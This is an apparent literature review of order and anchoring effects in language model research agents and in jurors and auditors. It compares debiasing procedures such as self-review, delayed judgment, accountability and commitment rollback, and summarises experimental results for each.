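One analysis covered 54 cases in which the patient had two equally severe diagnoses and the opening complaint belonged to one of them (the opening diagnosis). Four open-weight models played the doctor in a total of 216 consultations. After each question, a model instance with a fresh context judged which diagnoses the evidence so far supported, without seeing the doctor model's hypotheses. The opening diagnosis led the second by 8 percentage points at the start and by 16 when the doctor stopped. In 46% of consultations, the second diagnosis never appeared in these judgments before the doctor stopped, compared with 31% for the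 opening diagnosis.

Kesmen and colleagues attribute the growing lead to the doctor's choice of questions, because the judge was neutral. This is plausible, but the lead's 95% interval is 3 to 13 points at the start and 2 to 29 at the end, so the growth is uncertain. The judge also read each transcript in its original order, with the opening complaint at the top, and the doctor's questions may have hinted at what it suspected. Giving the judge only the answers, in shuffled order, would show how much of the lead came from the choice of questions.

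Another experiment shows the influence of the opening much more clearly. The researchers interviewed each of 195 patients twice, swapping which of two equally severe diagnoses supplied the opening findings. GPT-5.6 identified the opening diagnosis 65% of the time and the other one 32% of the time. Gemma-4 identified them 58% and 41% of the time. Each patient's full record was the same in both interviews, so the opening caused the difference, though it could have affected both which evidence was collected and how the models weighed it.

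Kesmen and colleagues came closest to separating how well an agent collects evidence from how well it judges that evidence. They compared GPT-5.6 with a decision tree, a simple program that picks each question based on the previous answers. Both chose from the same 49 questions about patients with respiratory illnesses. The researchers then gave each set of answers to two readers, a statistical classifier and a new call to GPT-5.6. The table shows how often each reader named exactly the right pair of illnesses in 168 patients who had two.

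| Evidence | Read by the classifier | Read by GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to GPT-5.6's questions | 45.8% | 13.7% |
| Answers to the tree's questions | 73.2% | 23.2% |
| Full record | 78.6% | 26.2% |

The classifier scored 27 points lower when it read the answers to GPT-5.6's questions than when it read the answers to the tree's. The number of questions can't explain this, because GPT-5.6 nearly always asked all 20 it was allowed and the tree asked 7.5 on average. But GPT-5.6 also did far worse than the classifier when both had the full record, so better questions alone would not bring it up to the classifier's level. Part of that second gap is artificial, because the tree and the classifier had both learned from patients produced by the same generator.

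Like the replay design, this experiment keeps the evidence fixed and changes the reader. But it never shuffles the evidence, so GPT-5.6's poor reading could have causes unrelated to order.

### Blocking and undoing early commitments

Research agents often build on an early claim without checking it again. For *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 2,790 research runs and had experts mark the steps that introduced or relied on harmful errors. Two-thirds of the runs contained at least one such step. Anchoring errors were less common than gaps in the evidence, but runs with anchoring errors were more likely to fail. Hard questions could explain this correlation by making both anchoring and failure more likely.

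Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *DEEPREWIND*, tested how easily early evidence leads an agent to commit. They gave a GPT-4o agent research tasks with invented evidence planted at the start, and counted how often the agent avoided adopting the planted position without independent support from the web. They ran the same tasks with and without DeepRewind, their software for controlling the agent's commitments.

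| Planted evidence | Ordinary agent resisted | Agent with DeepRewind resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the proposition under study | 43.8% | 72.4% |
| Opposes it | 38.2% | 76.0% |
| Distracts from it | 61.2% | 83.4% |

Planted evidence, whether supporting or opposing, swayed the ordinary agent more often than not. Planting a document changes the evidence as well as the order, so this result doesn't measure an order effect. To measure one, the researchers would have to plant the same document late in half the runs.

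They also ranked five competing beliefs by plausibility and gave the agent either the most or the least plausible as its starting hypothesis. Evidence the agent went on to collect invalidated 46.4% of its commitments when it started with the least plausible belief, and 24.0% when it started with the most plausible. DeepRewind reduced these figures to 20.2% and 8.5%.

#### How DeepRewind works

DeepRewind keeps a map of the agent's sources, claims, hypotheses, plans and drafts, and of how they depend on each other. Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts how the conclusion would change the map. The software then calculates a risk:

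risk = average of (narrowing, information loss, recovery cost) × (1 − chance of exposing a mistake)

Narrowing is how far the conclusion would shut out rival hypotheses, information loss is the share of contrary evidence it would set aside, and recovery cost is how much work the agent would have to redo if the conclusion were wrong. Each ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the conclusion that the supplier is insolvent scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6, which average 0.6. If later research has a 20% chance of exposing a mistake, the risk is 0.6 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.48. That exceeds the limit of 0.35, so DeepRewind blocks the conclusion and the agent keeps looking. If the chance is 50%, the risk is 0.30 and the agent may accept the conclusion. DeepRewind also blocks any claim on which the evidence is closely divided.

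The weak point is that GPT-4o itself usually estimates the chance of exposing a mistake. If its estimate is 65% or more, the risk cannot exceed the limit, however drastic the conclusion.

Once the agent has accepted a conclusion, DeepRewind recalculates its belief in the underlying claim as evidence arrives:

log-odds of the claim = starting value + weighted support − weighted opposition

Because this is a sum, the order of the documents doesn't affect the result as long as their weights don't depend on when the agent read them. The software starts a rollback when a reliable source provides strong contrary evidence and the belief has fallen below 0.5. It withdraws the conclusion and any reasoning that served only to justify it. It also marks as out of date any plans and draft text that relied on the conclusion, and keeps findings with independent support. For example, if audited accounts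 refute the insolvency claim, the agent loses its draft recommendation but keeps the delivery records.

#### What it gained

On one set of research tasks, GPT-4o's reports contained 16.2% of the expected findings without DeepRewind and 19.6% with it. The figure was 19.0% with blocking alone and 17.8% with rollback alone, so preventing bad commitments helped more than undoing them. The full system took 14% longer to run. GPT-5.4 improved by a similar amount, from 36.5% to 40.3%. However, Abaskohi and colleagues ran the tests with planted evidence and poor hypotheses only on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

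The share of invalidated commitments can miss the strongest collection effects, because a commitment counts as invalidated only if the agent finds the contrary evidence. An agent that searched only for supporting evidence would have almost no invalidated commitments. A lesser problem is that rollback can't lower the share, because a commitment counts as invalidated before rollback begins.

### Keeping several hypotheses open

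Other systems are designed to keep the first idea from controlling the whole search. Zhou and colleagues found that about 78% of failed runs on BrowseComp went wrong in the early exploration stage, compared with about 6% on GAIA, a set of general research tasks. Their method, HypoSearch, generates up to five hypotheses and gives each its own search, with a limited budget and no access to evidence from the other searches. Each search returns a summary of the evidence for and against its hypothesis, and another model call compares the summaries.

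HypoSearch raised the accuracy of Qwen3.5-122B on a small version of BrowseComp from 46.7% to 60.0%. But running the ordinary agent five times and keeping the most confident answer gave 58.3%, so most of the gain seems achievable by running separate searches, without assigning them different hypotheses. HypoSearch did use about 29% fewer tool calls than the five full runs.

*TreeSeeker* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) instead lets one agent move between branches of a search tree. In each round, a model rates the value, uncertainty and risk of continuing a branch, trying an alternative, or abandoning a branch and returning to an earlier point. Each rating is 0, 1 or 2, and the agent takes the option with the highest value plus uncertainty minus risk. The software stores evidence with the branch that produced it, so the failure of one idea doesn't get mixed up with the findings of another. TreeSeeker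 scored 56.3 on a set of web research questions, and removing the ability to branch and return lowered its score by 8.3 points.

Both teams measured accuracy, so neither result shows that an order effect became smaller. A branch still has a first document, and the model that compares the branches still reads their summaries in some order. Swapping the top two search results, as Xiao and Yu did, would test whether these agents are less sensitive to order than ordinary agents.

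### When early documents survive only as a summary

In long research sessions, compaction replaces earlier turns with a summary. The version described in *CompactionRL* (2026) also keeps a few of the latest turns, so the agent has the full text of late documents but only its own reading of early ones. According to *Slipstream* (2026), many systems compact well before the context window is full.

Summarising earlier evidence could push the order gap in either direction. Suppose the software summarises the first seven of ten supplier reports and keeps the last three in full. If the model relies more on detailed text, the last three will count too much, which is a recency effect. If the summary contains a firm conclusion, the agent may interpret the last three in light of it, which is a primacy effect.

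An agent can also count evidence twice if its summary records both a favourable report and the conclusion the agent drew from it. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) proposes a partial remedy that checks whether each summary entry comes from a tool's output or from memory the agent had already saved, and removes entries that are only the agent's unsupported reasoning.

An agent needs more than an accurate running belief, which in theory is enough for its next update, if it later learns that the supplier paid for one of the early reports. To correct its belief, the agent has to know which report that was and how much it contributed, and a summary of only the conclusion doesn't include this. *Beyond Compaction* (2026) points out that an agent can't detect errors in a summary from the compacted context alone. Keeping the original documents outside the context window, where the agent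 can reopen them, would solve this part of the problem.

No published experiment seems to vary the order of evidence across a compaction step. Work on compaction mostly measures whether agents complete their tasks, and *CompactionRL* reports that success depends on the quality of the summary. An experimenter could give an agent the same ten reports in two orders, with compaction switched on in half the runs, and compare how much the order changes the agent's conclusions with and without compaction.

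### Drift as reading accumulates

Reading can also change an agent's answers on subjects it isn't investigating. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked six models 51 political survey questions before and after the models read up to 80,000 words of conservative or progressive writing. In another condition, the models researched the same topics on the web themselves. The table shows how often two of the models changed their stated position, and how often they changed their choice of action in a task where each option implied a position.

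| Model | Stated position, assigned reading | Stated position, own research | Action, assigned reading | Action, own research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |

The models' stated positions generally moved towards the politics of the texts they were assigned to read. Geng and colleagues suggest that research had less effect on these positions because research agents keep short excerpts and summaries instead of whole books. If so, summarising might protect an agent from drift even though it discards evidence. But the models' actions changed about as often after research as after assigned reading, so any protection may apply only to stated positions.

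The researchers also hid up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each survey question. In a small test with conservative texts, Grok 4 still changed its answer 83% to 90% of the time, compared with 90% when it could read the full text. They conclude that the drift comes more from the overall framing of a text than from specific facts. A long book could still contain relevant sentences that their similarity measure missed.

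An experiment that adds up the effects of individual documents on one question would miss this kind of drift. The drift could also change what an agent chooses to read next. Geng and colleagues did not vary the order of the texts, so their results can't show whether a model that reads a conservative book and then a progressive one ends up with a different outlook than if it had read them in the opposite order.

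## Debiasing procedures tested on jurors and auditors

Order effects matter in court because trial rules fix who speaks last. American prosecutors usually get a final rebuttal. In Germany, the defendant speaks last and the prosecution may not reply, according to *Defendant Should Have the Last Word* (Engel, Glöckner and Timme, 2017). If jurors or judges give too much weight to whatever they hear last, the American rule favours conviction and the German rule favours acquittal.

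Auditors face a similar problem when they decide whether a company is a "going concern", meaning roughly that it will survive the next twelve months. Their professional standards require them to consider both facts that cast doubt on the company's survival and facts that might offset them, so the evidence is usually mixed. Koch, Koehler and Yankova (2016), in *Professional Skepticism and Auditor Judgment*, note that the standards generally do not specify the order in which to process it. A biased judgment can also spread, because senior auditors build on the judgments of junior staff.

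### How large the bias is in auditors

Ashton and Ashton published five experiments in 1988 that used simplified audit problems. Auditors' changes in belief depended on both the order of the evidence and how it was presented. Auditors also changed a belief more when evidence contradicted it than when evidence supported it, much as the contrast rule would later predict.

*Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* tested 251 experienced auditors on more realistic cases in four experiments. When all the evidence supported the same conclusion, its order made no detectable difference. In one of the two experiments with mixed evidence, only auditors who gave a judgment after every item showed recency, while in the other even those who judged once at the end did.

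Koch and colleagues asked 161 auditors at a large firm in Germany, with an average of 11 years' experience, to estimate the chance that a struggling company would survive. The auditors read two favourable and two unfavourable items and revised their estimate after each one. The average final estimate was 48.7% when the favourable items came first and 63.4% when they came last. These averages give an order gap of −0.60, or −0.51 after correcting for a small difference in the starting estimates. Misreading can't explain much of the gap, because the auditors later mistook favourable items for unfavourable ones, or the reverse, only 1.8% of the time. Another 92 auditors, who read eight longer items and gave one estimate at the end, also showed recency.

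*Are Spanish auditors skeptical in going concern evaluations?* also found an order effect, in an experiment with 81 auditors and 104 postgraduate students. But Monroe and Ng (2000), in *An examination of order effects in auditors' inherent risk assessments*, found none among 70 auditors who judged how prone a company's accounts were to serious error. Those auditors may have leaned towards caution regardless of what they read last. Trotman and Wright (2000) reviewed the audit experiments and called the results mixed. A debiasing study therefore has to show an order effect in people who did not use the procedure before it can show that the procedure removes one.

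### Having to justify the judgment

Accountability, in this research, means expecting to explain a judgment to someone else. Kennedy (1993), in *Debiasing Audit Judgment with Accountability*, set out a theory of which biases it should reduce. Some biases occur because people could do better but do not think the extra work is worth it. Accountability should reduce these by raising the reward for careful work. It should not help with biases that come from the information people have in front of them or in memory, because trying harder does not change that information.

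Kennedy placed recency in the first group and the curse of knowledge in the second. The curse of knowledge is people's inability to fully set aside what they know. For example, an auditor who knows that a company went bankrupt may overestimate how well earlier auditors could have predicted it.

The experiments matched the theory. MBA students showed recency, and accountability removed it. Professional auditors showed no recency to begin with, which Kennedy attributed to habits from a job where they constantly have to defend their conclusions. Accountability did not reduce the curse of knowledge in either group.

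That last explanation now looks doubtful, because the German auditors tested by Koch and colleagues presumably had the same habits yet showed recency. A simpler explanation is task difficulty. Kennedy's eight items averaged 13 words each, and Kennedy classed the task as simple for auditors but complex for students. The items Koch and colleagues used averaged 48 words in their first experiment and 73 in their second. Being accountable at work may not protect auditors from recency when the evidence is harder to read.

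#### Does effort really cure order effects?

Koch and colleagues found some support for the effort theory. In their second experiment, auditors who scored higher on a questionnaire about professional scepticism put more effort into the case, and greater effort was associated with less recency. However, the researchers did not assign the auditors to be sceptical, so some other trait could explain the result. In the first experiment, the order effect did not detectably vary with the overall scepticism score. It varied only with scores on the part of the questionnaire about examining evidence, and that result was borderline.

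Other experiments suggest that effort can itself produce order effects. In *Order effects in assessments of sporting ability* (Smith, 2009), ultimate frisbee players watched footage of another player whose catching and throwing either declined or improved. When they rated the player once at the end, they gave the most weight to early performance. Accountability did not remove this primacy effect. In a separate experiment, only people who were highly motivated to think showed a primacy effect.

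Engel and colleagues describe a similar result from 1990, when Saul Kassin and others showed mock jurors an ambiguous piece of evidence with a lawyer's explanation before or after it. People who enjoy thinking hard were more influenced by an explanation that came before the evidence, and other people by one that came after. These results may mean that effort shifts weight from late evidence to early evidence. If so, more effort would reduce a recency bias but could create a primacy bias in someone who started out balanced. This is still a guess, because neither experiment assigned people to think more or less.

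The timing of accountability also matters. In a 1983 experiment by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, 72 students read the evidence against a murder suspect. Early evidence influenced their judgments more than later evidence did (a primacy effect), unless they knew before reading that they would have to justify their opinion. Learning this only after reading did not remove the effect. This fits the idea that early evidence changes how people read what follows, since students who were told afterwards could no longer read more carefully.

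*Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes* adapted Tetlock's design for professionals. Participants read 18 items about a bankrupt semi-public organisation, a Dutch case moved to a German setting, and judged whether its chief executive had mismanaged it. They could not take notes or return to earlier items. Both the 86 students and the 77 regulators showed a recency effect, which was slightly larger among the regulators.

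Many participants in those two groups missed the message that they would have to explain themselves, so the researchers tried again with a stronger message, this time on 85 judges and other legal professionals. The accountable participants remembered more arguments and made fewer mistakes. According to the paper's abstract, accountability also prevented recency, but the main results on accountability concern memory, accuracy and style of reasoning. They show that accountable people read more carefully, but don't show that order affected them less.

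Encouraging people to consider everything can also backfire when much of the material is irrelevant, because they may give some weight to that too.

### Writing the evidence down

Auditors routinely document their work, so documentation would be an easy remedy if it helped. Cushing and Ahlawat (1996), in *Mitigation of Recency Bias in Audit Judgment*, tested whether it reduces recency, and Koch and colleagues cite the result as evidence that it does. They interpret documentation as another way to increase effort. An auditor who has to write about every item can't skim the early ones and base a judgment on the last.

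A written record also lets the auditor compare items side by side without relying on memory, and it lets a superior check the reasoning, which makes the auditor accountable. An experimenter could separate these effects by having some auditors write notes that nobody else will read and others write notes that they must hand in before giving their judgment.

The form of the record may matter too. *Audit Documentation Methods* compared detailed working papers with short summary memos, measuring auditors' memory, how many errors they caught and whether they recognised a possibly fraudulent pattern. It did not vary the order of the evidence, so it does not directly show which form of documentation reduces order effects.

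### Going back over the evidence

The most promising result in auditing comes from *Eliminating recency with self‐review* (Ashton and Kennedy, 2002). Staff auditors showed recency when judging whether a company was a going concern. A simple self-review, in which auditors went back over the evidence before settling on a judgment, eliminated the effect. Auditors who reviewed their work were also less likely to choose an audit report that contradicted their own judgment.

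Rereading alone should not produce this result. In the earlier example with two favourable and two critical reports, the belief-adjustment equation left a reader at 0.30 when the favourable reports came first and at 0.70 when they came last. If both readers reread the reports in the same order and adjust after each one, they end at 0.27 and 0.73. The order gap grows from −1.74 to −2.00 because the last reports again have the most influence.

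If the equation describes auditors reasonably well, self-review must therefore change how they combine the evidence. An auditor who can see the whole file can weigh the favourable items against the unfavourable ones in a single step instead of adjusting a running opinion. This suggests that sorting the items by topic or by the side they support before reviewing them would improve the procedure.

The size of the benefit is still uncertain. Researchers often say they have eliminated an effect once it is no longer statistically significant, but a smaller effect could remain. The auditors in this experiment were also junior staff doing a specific task. Still, unlike most work on memory or comprehension, the experiment measured recency first without the procedure and then with it.

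### Experience and review by a superior

Experience might help auditors recognise which facts matter and so pay less attention to which came last, but the evidence is mixed. Messier and Tubbs (1994), in *Recency effects in belief revision*, found less recency among more experienced auditors. Jensen, Lew and Chan (1996), in *Order effects and the extent of substantive testing*, found about as much recency among experienced auditors as among their less experienced colleagues. Their 57 auditors read two positive and two negative items, in one order or the other, and then judged whether a company's internal controls would prevent serious errors. The experiments by Koch and colleagues, which included only people with at least three years in auditing, also show that ordinary experience does not eliminate recency.

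Audit firms also rely on senior staff to check junior staff's work. Messier and Tubbs tested what happens when a reviewer receives a subordinate's judgment that contains a recency effect. They expected the reviewer's experience to affect how much of that bias remained after review, but found only weak support for this.

Ordinary review may not work well, because the reviewer sees the subordinate's conclusion along with the evidence and can anchor on it. A reviewer who reads the file in the same order may also repeat the subordinate's mistake and take the agreement as confirmation. A fairer test of review would present the evidence in a different order and withhold the subordinate's conclusion until the reviewer had reached one.

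### Putting dates on the evidence

People may give late evidence extra weight because they assume it is more recent. If so, putting dates on the documents should help them distinguish a document's age from its place in the file. *“Order Effects” Revisited* tested this with auditors who read mixed evidence about whether a company would survive.

Auditors who read dated items from oldest to newest showed about as much recency as auditors who read undated items. When the reading order differed from the date order, auditors took the chronology into account, and the effect of reading order fell significantly. Their audit opinions also followed the trend in the dated evidence.

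Some of the apparent recency may therefore have been a sensible response to a trend in the company's condition. When the reading order matches the dates, an experimenter can't tell that response from a bias towards the last page. Auditors who read undated items may have guessed that the file was in date order.

### Changing the order of proof

Courts can change who goes first and last more easily than they can ask jurors to reread a trial. In the larger of two experiments, Engel and colleagues had 332 people act as jurors in an online case about money stolen from a company safe. Each person saw each item of evidence once. The table shows the results for those who gave only a final judgment.

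| Order of the evidence | Average estimated probability of guilt | Guilty verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Incriminating first, exculpating last | 54.0% | 28% |
| Roughly alternating | 64.5% | 41% |
| Exculpating first, incriminating last | 68.7% | 55% |

The order gap between the two extreme orders is −0.63, close to the gap among German auditors. An earlier experiment with 221 people compared only the alternating order with the one that put incriminating evidence first. According to Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, 40% convicted in the alternating order and 32% when incriminating evidence came first. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimated probability of guilt differed significantly between the two orders.

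Giving the defence the last word makes the recency effect favour the defence but does not reduce it. A legal system may want this, since most people consider it worse to convict an innocent defendant than to acquit a guilty one. Alternating the two sides' evidence comes closer to debiasing, because neither side finishes with a long uninterrupted block.

However, a result between two extremes can still be wrong. The researchers chose a version of the case in which Bayes' rule puts the probability of guilt above 99.9%, and all three groups' estimates were far below that. Alternating the evidence could make a verdict depend less on who speaks last but still leave jurors much too unsure.

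#### When the first side has the advantage

Some jury experiments don't find recency, so a rule that corrects for recency could make some judgments worse. Engel and colleagues describe a 1969 experiment in which mock jurors read one side's case, gave a tentative verdict, then read the other side's case and gave another. They then heard a forceful prosecution speech. The side whose case came first had a clear advantage. In a 1985 experiment, the defence won more acquittals when it made its opening statement early.

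In *Witnesses and Their Testimony*, Pennington (1982) argued that earlier experiments had not simulated courtroom procedure well enough. Pennington's experiment kept the structure of a criminal trial but varied the order of witnesses and testimony. Mock jurors convicted most often when the strongest witnesses for guilt came first and gave their strongest testimony first. This Pennington is not Nancy Pennington, who helped develop the story model.

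This need not contradict the finding by Engel and colleagues. A side might do best by presenting its case last and opening that case with its strongest witness. The strong opening witness gives jurors a framework for the testimony that follows, and going last leaves the whole case fresh in their minds. But other experiments fit this explanation less neatly. In 1972, Laurens Walker, John Thibaut and a colleague varied the order of the sides and whether each side built up from weak to strong evidence or the reverse. They found a significant recency effect in three of the four conditions.

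How a lawyer addresses the opposing evidence may matter as much as when the lawyer does so. In a 1962 experiment by Chester Insko, some statements dealt only with the evidence for one side, and others also answered the evidence against it. The more complete statement had the advantage in two situations. Recency appeared when it followed a one-sided statement, and primacy appeared when it came first and the mock jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute.

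The legal scholar Emily Spottswood has proposed having a neutral person, usually the judge in a jury trial, introduce the dispute and decide the order of the witnesses, which the parties now choose. Spottswood suggests testing the system in randomly chosen jurisdictions. A judge would still have to put some witness last, and until the system is tested, there is no direct evidence that neutral control reduces order effects.

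### Asking for an opinion before the end

Judging after every item tends to produce recency, so one remedy is to ask for a single judgment at the end. Qiao and Lagnado found no detectable order effect when mock jurors judged each side's evidence as a block. In a 1998 experiment that Engel and colleagues describe, José Kerstholt and Janet Jackson found recency whenever mock jurors estimated guilt after each item. Those who gave one estimate at the end showed recency only if they had received background information.

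The opposite remedy worked in Smith's frisbee study. Participants showed primacy when they rated the player once at the end. Rating each clip removed the primacy, but a delay of similar length without ratings did not. The right frequency of judgment therefore depends on the bias. Asking for ratings more often can correct primacy, but it can also create recency where there was no bias.

Asking jurors for a single opinion halfway through seems to reduce the order effect less. Engel and colleagues asked some of their mock jurors which verdict they favoured after half the evidence. Among those who had seen only incriminating evidence, 60.5% leaned towards guilt, compared with 11.9% of those who had seen only exculpating evidence. The final judgments still favoured whichever side's evidence came last. The halfway question reduced the order effect on the estimated probability of guilt by 4 percentage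 points, but the margin of error was about 14 points, so a moderate change in either direction remains possible.

The result is surprising because early opinions do change how people read later evidence. Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* describes research by Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo in which 126 students read about a mock civil case, and their tentative leanings biased how they viewed new evidence. This bias favours the first side, but the last side can still win if jurors give its evidence enough extra weight. In that case, preventing early opinions might leave the recency effect unchanged or even increase it.

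### Letting jurors talk during the trial

Judges traditionally forbid jurors to discuss a case before all the evidence is in, because they worry that jurors will make up their minds too early. Several American states have relaxed this rule for civil trials. Supporters hope that discussion will help jurors understand the evidence while they still remember it clearly.

In 2018, Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung used mock civil juries to test whether discussing a case before deliberation biases verdicts. Some juries talked briefly between the plaintiff's case and the defence's, and the experimenters varied which side the strongest evidence favoured and whether it came early or late. According to Palo Alto University's *Predeliberation Juror Discussion Leads to Bias in Jury Deliberation*, discussion did bias verdicts. Juries that had talked gave more weight to evidence they heard afterwards, the opposite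 of what critics had feared. Overall, the rate of verdicts for the plaintiff differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that could talk and those that could not.

Kerr and Jung suggest that jurors treated the early evidence as "already covered" and spent their final deliberations on the rest. If so, reviewing half the evidence may be worse than reviewing none, because people then feel free to ignore that half later. A judge could warn jurors about this, but Kerr and Jung consider the research on such warnings discouraging and prefer to keep the ban on early discussion.

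A large field experiment in Arizona seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Permitting Jury Discussions During Trial*, Hannaford, Hans and Munsterman (2000) compared real civil trials that were randomly assigned to allow or prohibit early discussion of the evidence among jurors. Judges agreed with the juries' verdicts about equally often in both groups. In *Speaking rights*, members of the same team concluded that early discussion did not appear to lead to prejudgment.

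But the judges' agreement is a poor measure of an order effect. Suppose discussion raises the plaintiff's chance of winning by 13 points when the plaintiff's best evidence comes late and lowers it by 13 points when that evidence comes early. If both orders are equally common, the plaintiff's average chance of winning will not change, even though discussion affects every case. The Arizona researchers did not control when the strong evidence appeared, so their result cannot rule out the bias that Kerr and Jung found.

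### Taking notes and hearing the law first

Note-taking should help if jurors underweight early testimony because they have forgotten it. Researchers have mostly studied whether notes improve memory and understanding, which does not show whether notes reduce order effects. A juror can remember every witness and still give the last one too much weight. Notes could also add bias if a juror writes a full page about the first witness and a few lines about the tenth.

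The regulators who judged the bankrupt organisation could not take notes, and they showed recency. An easy and direct test would be to repeat the experiment, letting half the participants take notes, and see whether the order effect is smaller for them. Comparing their notes with their final judgments would show whether better memory was the reason.

Judges can also explain the law before the evidence instead of only afterwards. Jurors who already know what the prosecution has to prove could judge each fact by its relevance to the charge, instead of forming a general impression of the defendant and fitting it to a legal category later. Campbell, in *The Effects of Timing and Type of Judge's Instructions and Jurors' Beliefs*, had 83 students judge a simulated child sexual abuse case, with instructions either after the testimony or both before and after it. The study did not vary the order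 of the evidence. Early instructions can change how often mock jurors convict, but that does not show that they make the order of witnesses matter less. To test this, researchers would have to vary both the timing of the instructions and the order of the evidence.

### Deliberating after the evidence

There are two strong reasons to doubt that deliberation corrects order effects, even though it seems like a natural way to do so. Twelve jurors together remember more than one does, and a juror who dwells on the final witness may hear from another who remembers the first.

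*Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries, describes interviews with jurors from 225 trials. The verdict that the majority favoured on the first ballot became the final verdict over 90% of the time. Deliberation could therefore enlarge an order effect. Suppose twelve jurors vote independently at the rates that Engel and colleagues found. A majority for conviction would form in about 3% of juries that heard the exculpating evidence last and 53% of juries that heard the incriminating evidence last. If the majority always won, a 27-point difference in individual jurors' votes would become a 50-point difference in juries' verdicts.

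The other reason is that jurors hear the evidence in the same order, so they tend to make the same mistake. *Should juries deliberate?* argues against free discussion partly from Condorcet's jury theorem, which says that a majority becomes more reliable as the group grows if its members judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. Discussion destroys this independence, but a shared order damages it before anyone speaks, so replacing discussion with a secret vote would not remove an order effect. A group could cancel out the bias if its members received the evidence in different orders, but a court can't arrange this in a single trial.

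An auditing experiment offers weak support for group discussion. Rambing, Utami and Kristianti (2019), in *Analyzing the recency effects on long series audit information*, asked 81 accounting students to judge a company's internal controls before and after talking in groups of four or five. Students who had received a long series of items one at a time made better judgments after discussion, whichever order the items came in. When students had received all the items together with the positive ones first, discussion did not correct the bias. The experiment had no comparison group of students who reconsidered the evidence alone, so the improvement may have come from judging the case again rather than from the discussion.

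### Strength of the evidence

The ratings in the table are based on the evidence that each procedure reduces order effects. Improving memory or understanding does not by itself raise a procedure's rating.

| Procedure | Why it might work | Evidence that it reduces order effects |
|---|---|---|
| Self-review | People weigh all the items together | Promising: removed recency in staff auditors, in one study |
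| Written documentation | People have to attend to every item | Promising but limited: reduced recency in one audit study |
| Accountability | People put in more effort | Mixed: removed recency in MBA students and primacy in Tetlock's students, but not primacy in frisbee players |
| Dates on the evidence | Readers can use chronology instead of reading order | Promising, in one study: reduced recency only when the two orders differed |
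| Professional experience | Experts know which facts matter | Mixed: less recency in one study, no difference in another |
| Review by a superior | Another person can catch the mistake | Weak: little support in the one direct test |
| Alternating the two sides | Neither side finishes with a long block | Moderate: intermediate judgments in one case, but not accurate ones |
| Giving the defence the last word | Recency then protects the defendant | None: changes who benefits from the bias |
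| One judgment at the end | People combine the evidence in one step | Mixed: often less recency, but sometimes primacy |
| A judgment after each item | People attend equally to every item | Reduced primacy in frisbee players, but often produces recency |
| Discussion during the trial | Jurors review evidence while it is fresh | Harmful in the one direct test: increased recency |
| Note-taking | Jurors remember early testimony | Untested: research has focused on memory and understanding |
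| Instructions before the evidence | Jurors know what each fact has to prove | Untested: studies moved the instructions, not the evidence |
| Group discussion after the evidence | Members remind each other of missed items | Weak: some improvement in students, without a control group |
| Jury deliberation | Jurors correct each other's mistakes | Untested, and majority influence could enlarge the bias |

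## Which procedures work on language model agents

Most procedures that researchers have tried on jurors and auditors have a close equivalent for an agent, but few experiments have tested whether the equivalents reduce order effects. Most experiments measured accuracy, which can improve while the order effect stays the same.

| Procedure for people | Equivalent for an agent | What researchers have measured |
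|---|---|---|
| One judgment at the end | No interim answers | Order effect |
| Self-review | Restating all the evidence before the verdict | Accuracy |
| Accountability | A demand for justification | Order effect |
| Written documentation | A running list of the evidence | Accuracy |
| Review by a superior | A fresh-context judgment | Accuracy |

### Delaying the judgment

Asking people for one judgment at the end may help them combine all the evidence in one step. The equivalent for an agent is to keep interim answers out of its context, either by not asking for them or by asking for them in a separate copy of the conversation.

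Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, tested for order effects with six simplified criminal cases from Polish courts. Each case had a block of incriminating evidence and a block of exonerating evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the defendant's guilt from 1 to 10, either after each block or only at the end. The table shows the final rating when the incriminating block came first minus the final rating when it came last, so a negative number means the later block had more influence (recency). The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with the same cases, whose participants included judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers.

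| Who judged | A rating after each block | One rating at the end |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −1.80 | −1.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.60 | −0.23 |
| People | −1.77 | −0.84 |

Asking only once reduced the recency effect by about a third in GPT-4o and by more than half in GPT-5.2 and in people. These figures come from raw averages, and the mix of cases varied by chance between conditions, but the reduction remained statistically significant in both models after the researchers adjusted for the case.

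Commitment to the interim rating doesn't explain this result. It would raise the final rating when the model read the incriminating block first and lower it when the model read the exonerating block first. In GPT-4o, the interim rating raised the final rating in both orders, by 0.70 and 1.27 points. Bessis and colleagues suggest replacing the interim rating with a neutral question to test whether answering twice is enough to cause the shift.

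The two GPT models resembled people here, but Cekinmez and colleagues found that many models had position biases opposite to those of humans. Delaying the judgment is therefore a reasonable first remedy, but developers should check its effect on their own model.

Another approach is to tell the model not to answer too early. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct option from medical multiple-choice questions and allowed models to decline to answer. Five models still chose an option about 70% of the time. A prompt that encouraged them to hold back when uncertain reduced this to 48%. On intact questions, the prompt lowered accuracy by about one point on average in four of the models and by more in Grok 3. The study did not vary the order of evidence, so it is unknown whether the prompt reduces order effects.

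Asking an agent to assess new evidence before it gives a verdict might also help. *DERELAB* (2026) is a benchmark that tests reasoning about conclusions that new facts can overturn. Models normally answer whether a conclusion still holds, then whether the latest fact strengthened or weakened it. After answering "yes" to the first question, one model was worse at recognising that the fact had weakened the conclusion. Reversing the questions removed this effect, but it did not eliminate confirmation bias on the benchmark's broader measure.

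### Restating all the evidence

In one study of staff auditors, self-review removed the recency effect, probably because it let them weigh all the evidence together. An agent that restates the evidence could also bring passages it would otherwise overlook closer to the question.

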